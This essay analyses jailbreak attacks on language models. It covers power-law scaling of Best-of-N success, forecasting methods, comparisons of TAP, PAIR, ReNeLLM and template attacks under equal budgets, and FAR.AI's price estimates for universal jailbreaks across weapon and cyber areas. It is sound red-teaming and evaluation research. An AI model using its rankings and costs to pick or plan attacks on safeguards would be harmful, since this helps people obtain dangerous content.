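Published Best-of-N results on the leading 2026 models are scarce. The closest evidence suggests that simple disguises now work poorly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of attack on both models and found that fixed templates did worst. Tree search, the family that includes TAP, did best, succeeding on 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Separate filters are another obstacle. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers.

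## Why success grows roughly as a power law

An attacker who has made 1,000 attempts on each of 100 requests may want to know how many more would succeed after another 9,000. A developer who can afford to test only the first 1,000 wants the same forecast. Hughes and colleagues found that their Best-of-N results followed a simple curve:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rates of 41%, 63% and 78% after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts give left-hand values of 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the value. Fitting the law to only the first two rates predicts 79% for the third.

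The exponent b was similar for many models, but a varied considerably. Hughes and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the final success rate, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points overall, with 4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high.

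### Fast for each request, slow for the set

It is puzzling that this curve rises so slowly. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. If p were the same for every request, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5%. The success rate after 1,000 attempts would then be 99.5%, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 63%.

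Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, describe this puzzle for jailbreaks and for mathematics problems, where repeated attempts produce the same slow curve. Reanalyzing the Best-of-N data, they found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each of the 159 requests, even though the average across requests fell slowly.

The explanation is that some requests are far harder than others. Suppose half of all requests have a p of 1 in 10, a quarter have 1 in 100, an eighth have 1 in 1,000, and so on without end, each group half as large as the one before and ten times as hard. The table shows the share of requests on which every attempt has failed:

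| Attempts per request | p = 1 in 10 | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 8% |

Failures in each group fall quickly once N is a few times larger than 1/p. The remaining failures then come from harder groups, where the search has had little success so far. Each group is ten times as hard as the one before it and half as large, so total failures halve with every tenfold increase in attempts.

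### Deriving the power law

In practice p varies continuously from request to request. Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply as p approaches 0, so a large share of requests are very hard.

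The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^N only raises the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral has the same form as the one that defines B:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

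Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the last fraction is very close to N^(−α). (When α is 1, it is exactly 1/(N + β).) This leaves

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad C=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}$$

The exponent is α, which depends only on how requests are distributed near p = 0. For the values of α and β that Feng and colleagues usually found, the approximation is accurate to within about one percentage point for 20 or more attempts.

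Hughes and colleagues' formula has −log(ASR) on the left instead of 1 − ASR. The two are nearly equal when ASR is close to 1, because −log(1 − x) is close to x for small x. They differ more at lower success rates, so a real curve can't follow both formulas exactly.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't assume a Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, success follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The shape of the distribution elsewhere doesn't affect the exponent. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to some limit, the exponent is 1. If no request has a p below some minimum, there is no power law, and the remaining failures disappear exponentially.

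They use this to explain an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which success rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the permitted attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the curve. The explanation makes sense, but it may depend on how responses were judged, because Hughes and colleagues saw the Llama 3 curve level off after human review.

### What the exponent costs

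Since C is the same for every N, one measured success rate is enough to replace it. Feng and colleagues' preferred forecast starts from the rate after n attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose that 100 attempts succeed on 50% of requests and that α is 0.3. After 10,000 attempts, the unbroken share is 0.5 × (1/100)^0.3, or about 13%, so the success rate is about 87%. Halving the remaining failures takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many attempts. (With the same starting point and exponent, Hughes and colleagues' formula predicts 84%.)

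The next table adds the cost at an assumed $0.001 per attempt, if the program stops working on a request once it succeeds. The last column divides the money spent since the previous row by the number of new successes:

| Attempts per request | Success rate | Cost per new success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | – |
| 1,000 | 75% | $1.15 |
| 10,000 | 87% | $11.50 |
| 100,000 | 94% | $115 |

The average number of attempts per jailbreak depends heavily on how many of the requests the attacker wants answered. An attacker who settles for the easiest three-quarters needs very few. Going from 87% to 94% takes a hundred times as many attempts per additional success as going from 50% to 75%.

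With a larger exponent α, the hard requests take far fewer attempts. If the success rate is 50% after 100 attempts, reaching 95% would take about 215,000 attempts per request when α is 0.3, but only about 4,600 when α is 0.6. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means risk grows rapidly with more attempts, but under their formula a small α means it grows slowly.

### Forecasting from small samples

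Feng and colleagues' method, SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), starts with a modest number of attempts on each request and finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The simpler method they compare it with uses each request's observed success rate as its true p, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unbreakable, however many more attempts the attacker makes. SABER treats the same result as evidence that p is low, and uses the results for the other requests to estimate how low.

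They tested three attacks (random augmentation, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1) on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Its worst error was 6.05 points, for augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini under the stricter judge, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. The average makes SABER look a little more accurate than it is, because several of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge were already near 100%, which left little room for error.

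Testing fewer requests reduced accuracy surprisingly little. With 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9. SABER can also estimate how many attempts it will take to reach a given success rate. For augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, it estimated from 200 attempts that reaching 95% would take 466, and the true number was 484.

These forecasts apply to one attack, one target model, one judge and one set of requests. Feng and colleagues warn that changing the requests may change α and β. The forecasts and the final rates both count whatever the automatic judge passes as a success, so a small forecasting error is not evidence that a person would agree with the judge.

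Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a Beta distribution to the counts, and explain the problems with fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. They used 10,000 recorded attempts on each item from sets of mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests (AdvBench). With little data, the straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. These fits treat the success rate itself as a power of N. Hughes and colleagues use a different formula, which can't exceed 100%.

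Two of their other objections do apply to it. Regression assumes independent data points, but the success rates at 50 and 100 attempts share attempts. A short run can also show the wrong slope. If a set contains many moderately hard requests and a few extremely hard ones, the moderate ones determine the early slope and the extreme ones the later slope, so a forecast from the early slope would be too high.

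Kazdan and colleagues also allocate attempts unevenly, always testing the request with the fewest successes so far. Whether an easy request has a p of 25% or 75% hardly affects a long-run forecast, since it succeeds almost at once either way. Consistent with this, they found that estimating an upper limit on p as part of the model did not improve predictions, although Schaeffer and colleagues had needed such a limit to fit the observed success rates well.

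The method requires every attempt on a request to have the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. This rules out PAIR and TAP, which write each new prompt based on earlier failures, so the power law and its forecasts may not hold for those searches.

### Whether the exponent is constant

Two groups of results from 2026 challenge the simple power law in different ways. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack adds an exponential term:

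$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

The value of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If the attack raises p to at least some minimum for every request, μ roughly equals that minimum. With a minimum of 1%, the exponential term would matter little for the first few dozen attempts, but by 1,000 attempts it would cut the remaining failures by a factor of more than 20,000. The last few requests would then no longer take a very large number of attempts.

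In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses to plain requests, requests with GCG suffixes, and prompts from AutoDAN, another automated attack. Success on plain requests followed a power law. Under attack, the small model Llama 3.2 3B departed substantially from the power law, while the much stronger GPT-4.5 stayed close to it. The main trends held for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and for requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The paper also derives both patterns from a theoretical model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which an attack acts like a magnetic field that favors unsafe answers.

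Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the exponential term. In this account, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests, so p has a log-normal distribution. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent slowly rises as N grows. The table shows the exponent that Biroli measured at different points on the curve for Qwen2.5 7B, using two automatic judges:

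| Attempts | Granite Guardian | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations per request and used it to forecast the results of 10,000. On two Qwen models, the forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, depending on the Qwen model and the judge. Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.26 to 1.95.

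A rising exponent would also explain errors in the earlier studies. Forecasts that assume a constant exponent should come out too low, as Hughes and colleagues found for models with high final success rates. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of its 12 combinations and too high in only two. This suggests a rising exponent, though most of those errors were small. The evidence specifically for a log-normal distribution is narrower. Biroli tested five open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, mostly on AdvBench requests and mostly with numerical noise instead of scrambled text. A smaller test with scrambled characters on one of the models gave a similar pattern.

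Biroli attributes the exponential term to the limited number of requests in a test set. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the others have succeeded, the remaining failure rate is that request's (1 − p)^N divided by the number of requests, which is a pure exponential. Among random subsets of the 400 requests, larger subsets entered the exponential phase later. If that phase reflected a minimum p set by the model, adding requests shouldn't have kept delaying it.

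The judge can also create an apparent minimum. If it wrongly passes some responses to every request, every request looks breakable and the last ones seem to fall exponentially. On Qwen2.5 3B, the exponential phase began after about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian as the judge. With the stricter HarmBench judge, it had not begun after 10,000 attempts, even though the responses were the same. For the 20 hardest requests, people checked responses that only Granite Guardian had flagged, and found that 2 of the 97 they could label were harmful. The p measured with Granite Guardian for these requests was mostly its false-positive rate, about 1.4% of responses.

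Halder and colleagues may still be right about strong attacks. They tested GCG and AutoDAN, which Biroli's model explicitly doesn't cover, and a good suffix could plausibly raise p for every request on a weak model. But they used a finite set of requests and an automatic judge, Mistral 7B, so both of Biroli's alternative explanations could apply to their results. Repeating their test with many more requests would help settle this. If p has a true minimum, the exponential phase would begin at about the same N however many requests were used, whereas a finite-set effect would make it begin later as requests were added.

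### Requests that may never succeed

Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any target request, though they add that much longer searches would have to confirm this. The fitted curves approach 100%, but they would do so even if some requests could never succeed, because beta and log-normal distributions allow p to be tiny but give no weight to p = 0.

This assumption is hard to test with data. In the earlier example, one request in 16 has a p of 1 in 100,000 or less. If p were actually zero for all of those requests, the success rate after 10,000 attempts would be 91.5% instead of 91.8%. That gap of 0.3 points is far smaller than the usual forecasting error, and nobody could detect it with a few hundred test requests. But after a million attempts, the rate would be 93.8% if p were zero for those requests and 97.9% if they were only very hard, and only the second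 rate would keep rising.

Longer tests don't remove the problem. Under Biroli's strictest labels, which required both judges to agree, 43 of the 400 requests to Qwen2.5 7B never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. A request with a p of one in a million would fail 10,000 times in a row 99% of the time, and a request with a p of zero would always fail, so the result hardly favors either explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that rates below one over the number of samples can't be measured directly. Kazdan and colleagues could not check their method below 1 in 10,000, and note that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they tested.

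Even a correct estimate of zero would apply only to the kind of search that produced it, because a request that never succeeds with scrambled letters may succeed quickly when paraphrased.

The distinction affects whether an attacker who wants one particular answer should keep paying. Suppose 10,000 attempts on a request have failed. If the example's pattern of ever harder groups continues indefinitely, the next 90,000 attempts, costing $90, have a 50% chance of success, and if those fail, the next 900,000 also have a 50% chance. If the hardest sixteenth of requests have a p of zero, the next 90,000 attempts have only a 27% chance, and if those fail, spending more is almost certainly a waste. The attacker can't tell from the failures which case applies.

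## Comparing search methods on equal budgets

Success rates rise with the number of attempts, so a published rate means little without that number. Papers on new attacks often compare rates based on very different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sends the plain request eight times under each of 49 sampling settings, and it counted as successful if the best of the 392 responses passed the judge. GCG got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

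When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. Most of the gain came from taking the best of many responses. Higher temperatures helped longer searches because they gave more requests a small chance of success per response instead of practically none.

Unequal budgets can also favor elaborate attacks. One large comparison gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request and the plain request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83%. The published rates were 88% for the best of the 17 methods and under 60% for most of them. The two studies used different judges, and some of the "harmful" requests were as mild as asking for tips on dating apps, so the 83% is less alarming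 than it looks. Still, an attack that uses 50 attempts ought to beat 50 repeats of the plain request.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B by changing how many responses each could draw. An attack that rewrites the request beat a fixed fictional template by 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 responses and the template drew one. When each could draw up to five, the template won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Changing the judge had an equally large effect. Translating requests into little-used languages ranked first of eight attacks, at 96%, when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model graded the replies.

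### What to count

For searches that only send prompts and read replies, most of the bill fits in one line:

$$\text{cost} = n_T c_T + n_A c_A + n_J c_J$$

Here n is the number of calls and c is the cost of each call, for the target model (T), the attacker model (A) and the judge (J). Researchers have tried three ways of reducing this to a quantity they can compare across search methods.

Counting attempts measures only n_T. Anyone can count attempts, even on a closed model, and the model's provider sees and limits them. But the count leaves out whatever the attacker does beforehand. Jailbreak-Zero made 30 attempts per request after 10,000 practice responses on other models, and a GCG suffix may need only one attempt once the search has produced it.

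The number of attacker calls, n_A, measures some of that work. It can't rank methods that use no attacker model, such as Best-of-N and fixed templates, because they all score zero. It also counts a call to a small open model the same as a call to an expensive commercial one.

Total computation puts everything on one scale, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use the standard estimate for running a model forward:

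$$C \approx 2NL$$

A forward pass takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many. For a target with 7 billion parameters, a 250-token reply takes 3.5 trillion operations (3.5 TFLOPs). One round of GCG with 128 candidates of 100 tokens takes about 183 TFLOPs, as much as 52 such replies. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens takes 32 TFLOPs, nine times as much as the reply.

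A FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware, but outsiders can only guess it for closed models. Comparing attacks by FLOPs also means counting computation on the attacker's own machine the same as calls to a provider that may suspend the account. The count also leaves out work that others have already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOPs attack.

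### Eleven attacks with the same limit on attempts

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured budgets mainly in attempts and recorded attacker calls separately. They ran 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with a limit of 100 attempts per request. Refusals, blocked replies and warm-up attempts all counted toward the limit. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two GPT-OSS models and GPT-4o, all at temperature 0. Llama Guard 4 judged the responses, and Qwen2.5 7B was the attacker model for methods that needed one.

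The table shows success rates on three of the targets and the average over all five. The last column is the average number of attempts per request, including failed searches. The researchers did not report this number for fixed templates, which run out after five or eight attempts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o | All five | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed templates** | | | | | |
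| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat (5) | 84.5% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | – |
| DeepInception (8) | 56.5% | 0% | 34.0% | 24.1% | – |
| **Random variation** | | | | | |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| **Attacker model** | | | | | |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
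| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |

Even with equal limits, the ranking depends on how high the limit is. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five attempts but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. Best-of-N's final lead is nine requests out of 200, which could be partly luck, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps. But they found the same reversal on JailbreakBench, another set of requests, when they averaged over the five models. TAP led by 36.4% to 27.2% after five attempts, the two tied at 59.6% after 30, and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100. The reversal didn't happen on GPT-4o, where Best-of-N never caught up with TAP.

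Judge errors may have inflated the scores of the longer searches. ReNeLLM usually finished within a few attempts, so the judge had far fewer chances to be wrong.

Some of the other scores are unstable. With the same attacker, Rainbow Teaming scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B for HarmBench requests but 47% for JailbreakBench requests, which looks more like a failed run than a real difference. Replacing Qwen with Mistral 7B as the attacker raised AutoDAN's average from 27.7% to 49.0%. ReNeLLM averaged above 98% with every combination of attacker and request set.

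### Old templates and new models

CodeAttack recasts a request as a programming task. With eight hand-written templates, it did better than Best-of-N and all but one of the attacker-model methods did with 100 attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single template succeeded on 62% of requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, similarly found the highest average success rates for attacks based on role-play and templates and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. These comparisons don't count the time people spent designing the templates.

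Templates do less well on more recent closed models. He and colleagues tested four of the methods on three such models, with 100 JailbreakBench requests, a limit of 20 attempts and GPT-4o as the judge:

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |

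The change of judge doesn't explain the drop, because with the same judge and limit, CodeAttack still succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests to the two GPT-OSS models, and Best-of-N on 33% and 36%. The simple methods probably became less effective because developers have trained newer models against known tricks, or filter them out. Best-of-N's average success rate on the three closed models was still rising when the test stopped, from 4.3% after ten attempts to 7.0% after 20. On the older models, it had needed about 30 attempts to match TAP.

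More search doesn't always make an attack stronger on the newest models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, just over half of TAP's successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in its first round. PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively and never revises it, was the strongest attack on Fable 5.1 and the cheapest in the study.

### Attempts against attacker calls

ReNeLLM needs few attempts because it does most of its work before it contacts the target. Its attacker model rewrites the request, and a filter checks that the rewritten version is still harmful. If it isn't, the attacker tries again. He and colleagues measured what each method needed to succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests with Llama 3.1 8B:

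| Method | Limit on attempts needed | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 |
| AutoDAN | not reached in 100 | – |

No attacker-model method needed both the fewest attempts and the fewest attacker calls, but the trade-off can be slight. On Llama 3.1 70B, with HarmBench requests and Mistral as the attacker, ReNeLLM needed one attempt and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed up to seven attempts and 3.79 attacker calls. The attacker-call figures omit calls to ReNeLLM's filter.

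Which method costs less depends on the relative prices of attacker calls and attempts on the target. PAIR makes about one attacker call per attempt, so it averaged roughly seven of each on Llama 3.1 8B. If filters and judges are excluded, ReNeLLM is cheaper when an attempt costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. An attempt would easily cost that much if the target were a leading commercial model and the attacker a small open one. If both were small open models, the two calls would cost about the same and PAIR would be cheaper.

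### The comparison in FLOPs

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, used total FLOPs instead. They compared four families of attack: optimization, self-refinement (in which a model revises its own prompts), selection among samples, and genetic algorithms. For each, they fitted success against computation with a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

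$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

Success rises quickly at first, reaches 63% of its ceiling S_max when the computation C equals C_0, and then levels off, while the power law for Best-of-N keeps rising toward 100%. A ceiling is plausible for methods that stop producing new approaches, as PAIR does in long streams. The apparent ceiling may also partly reflect the range of budgets tested, since a slowly rising power law can look flat over a narrow range.

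Prompting methods tended to get more success per FLOP than optimization methods. To find out why, Wang and colleagues treated each revision of a prompt as an optimization step and compared it with a step of an optimization method from the same state. The prompting step made more progress. Prompting methods also combined high success with text that was hard to detect.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found the same order with different tests. They measured the average computation, in TFLOPs, at which an attack had succeeded on half of 200 HarmBench requests:

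| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as templates. The absolute figures look too low, because by the researchers' own formula a single judgment should take about 32 TFLOPs. Counting judgments in full would narrow the ratios but probably not change the order, since each round of GCG also includes a reply and a judgment. The test stopped after ten rounds, whereas a GCG search normally runs for 500.

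GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. The largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest, so each GCG round takes about 14 times as much compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger target model and isn't evidence that working suffixes are rarer.

An earlier comparison had the opposite result. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* limited both total FLOPs and how far a prompt could depart from natural text. Under those limits, token-level optimization clearly beat attacks written by language models, according to the paper's abstract in *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning Technical Report 2024*. Attacker models were weaker in 2024, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 2024 paper also notes that some attacks start from ready-made prompts and suffixes, and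 no FLOP count includes the effort originally spent producing them.

The results of He and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are easier to reconcile. He and colleagues tested no gradient methods, so their results can't be compared with the finding that those methods require a lot of computation. Where the two studies overlap, they roughly agree: AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm, did worst of the attacker-model methods. They differ mainly in what they count toward the budget. A limit on attempts favors methods that do a lot of computation before each attempt, such as ReNeLLM, while a FLOPs total includes that computation and so favors Best-of-N, which does none.

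Both kinds of measurement show that the effort needed to find a rare phrasing depends on the search method as well as on the phrasing's rarity. On the same model and requests, the limit on attempts needed for 60% success ranged from one to 53 across methods, and one method never reached 60%. Each method draws its candidates from a different source and so has its own p. A developer who makes success ten times rarer for one method may barely affect another, and an attacker can choose the method that takes the least effort.

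Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. The training raised the computation that PAIR needed by 43% and the computation that templates needed by only 16%, and templates still needed the least of the three methods. But the training made the model easier to attack with GCG, which had never reached 50% on the original.

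## The price of a universal jailbreak and what experts still add

The searches compared above each try to get an answer to a single request, mostly from small or older models. An attacker with many questions would rather find one universal jailbreak and reuse it. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated the cost of finding one for the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Timm and colleagues, who ran the tests, also had an expert choose attacks by hand, so the study compares expert judgment with blind search.

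### How FAR.AI ran the tests

The researchers first broke known jailbreaks into 67 parts. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting a harmful request, and each can work as an attack by itself. The others are optional: 21 additions to the surrounding text, 17 ways of converting it into another form, and 6 follow-up messages. Most of the parts came from research papers, public code, and the forums and chat servers where people trade jailbreaks. The researchers usually rewrote what they found because companies patch the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. Even with limits on which parts could go together, more than 100 million combinations were possible.

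A program drew 1,000 of these at random, spread evenly over the 23 presentations, and chose the extras without regard to what was known to work. One experienced red-teamer then specified another 500 by hand, also spread evenly, but with extras that had worked well in the past. All 1,500 combinations stayed fixed during the test, even after refusals.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. When the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

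Trying every combination on every request to all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues cut this down with three stages, the first of which took 240,000 attempts:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per area. It went on to the next stage in an area only if it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests from that area and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
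3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

### The prices

The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one area:

| Model | Random search (of 1,000) | Expert's choices (of 500) | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
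| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

On Grok, one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak. Both pools also failed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Multiplying back gives about $3,700 for the whole random search on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker who wants only one jailbreak can stop at the first. For that case, Timm and colleagues' cost formula, which includes the eight-attempt screen and the correction for near-copies, gives these prices:

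| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The two ways of counting give different answers about which area is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the average cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24, the lowest figure it gives. Under the formula, though, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. The formula gives less weight to near-copies and to jailbreaks that barely reach 75%, and the cyber jailbreaks probably included many of one or the other. The difference between $24 and $206 hardly matters to anyone planning a serious attack.

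The $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. The announcement says it was enough for an attack that worked in every area, but neither pool contained a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. This may be because companies screen biology more heavily. Grok's provider rejected more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model produced anything, and Gemini's rejected nearly all of them, while both let through at least 90% of the radiological and nuclear ones. But Grok's provider also rejected 39% of plain chemistry requests, and chemistry was the cheapest area to jailbreak under the formula.

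All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as absolute prices.

### Pricing a jailbreak that nobody found

Timm and colleagues had no successes against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak. After 1,000 failures, the 3/n rule implies that an attacker would have to try at least 333 random candidates on average to find one that works, if there is one. They estimate that this would cost at least $14,200.

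This lower bound on the average cost reflects the size of the test more than the strength of the safeguards. It is the same for both models in every area, and for biology on Grok and Gemini. If ten times as many candidates had been tested and failed, the bound would have risen about tenfold without any change to the models. Because it applies to the average, a lucky attacker could pay less.

The bound may also be too high. Screening candidates before the full test of 103 attempts cut the estimated cost roughly five- to elevenfold in the areas where Grok and Gemini failed, yet the bound is $14,200 with or without screening. If nearly every candidate fails the eight-attempt screen, the bound should fall to about 8/103 of that under the published formula, or $1,100. FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold. With a bound of $1,100 and Grok's median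 of $164, the test would establish only a sevenfold gap, though the true gap could be far larger.

The test also left out every attack that adapts to the target during the search, including PAIR, TAP and GCG. Timm and colleagues excluded these methods because running them against so many requests would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop improving. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The $14,200 is therefore a minimum price only for blind search through one collection of known tricks, and a guided search could be cheaper.

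### What the expert added

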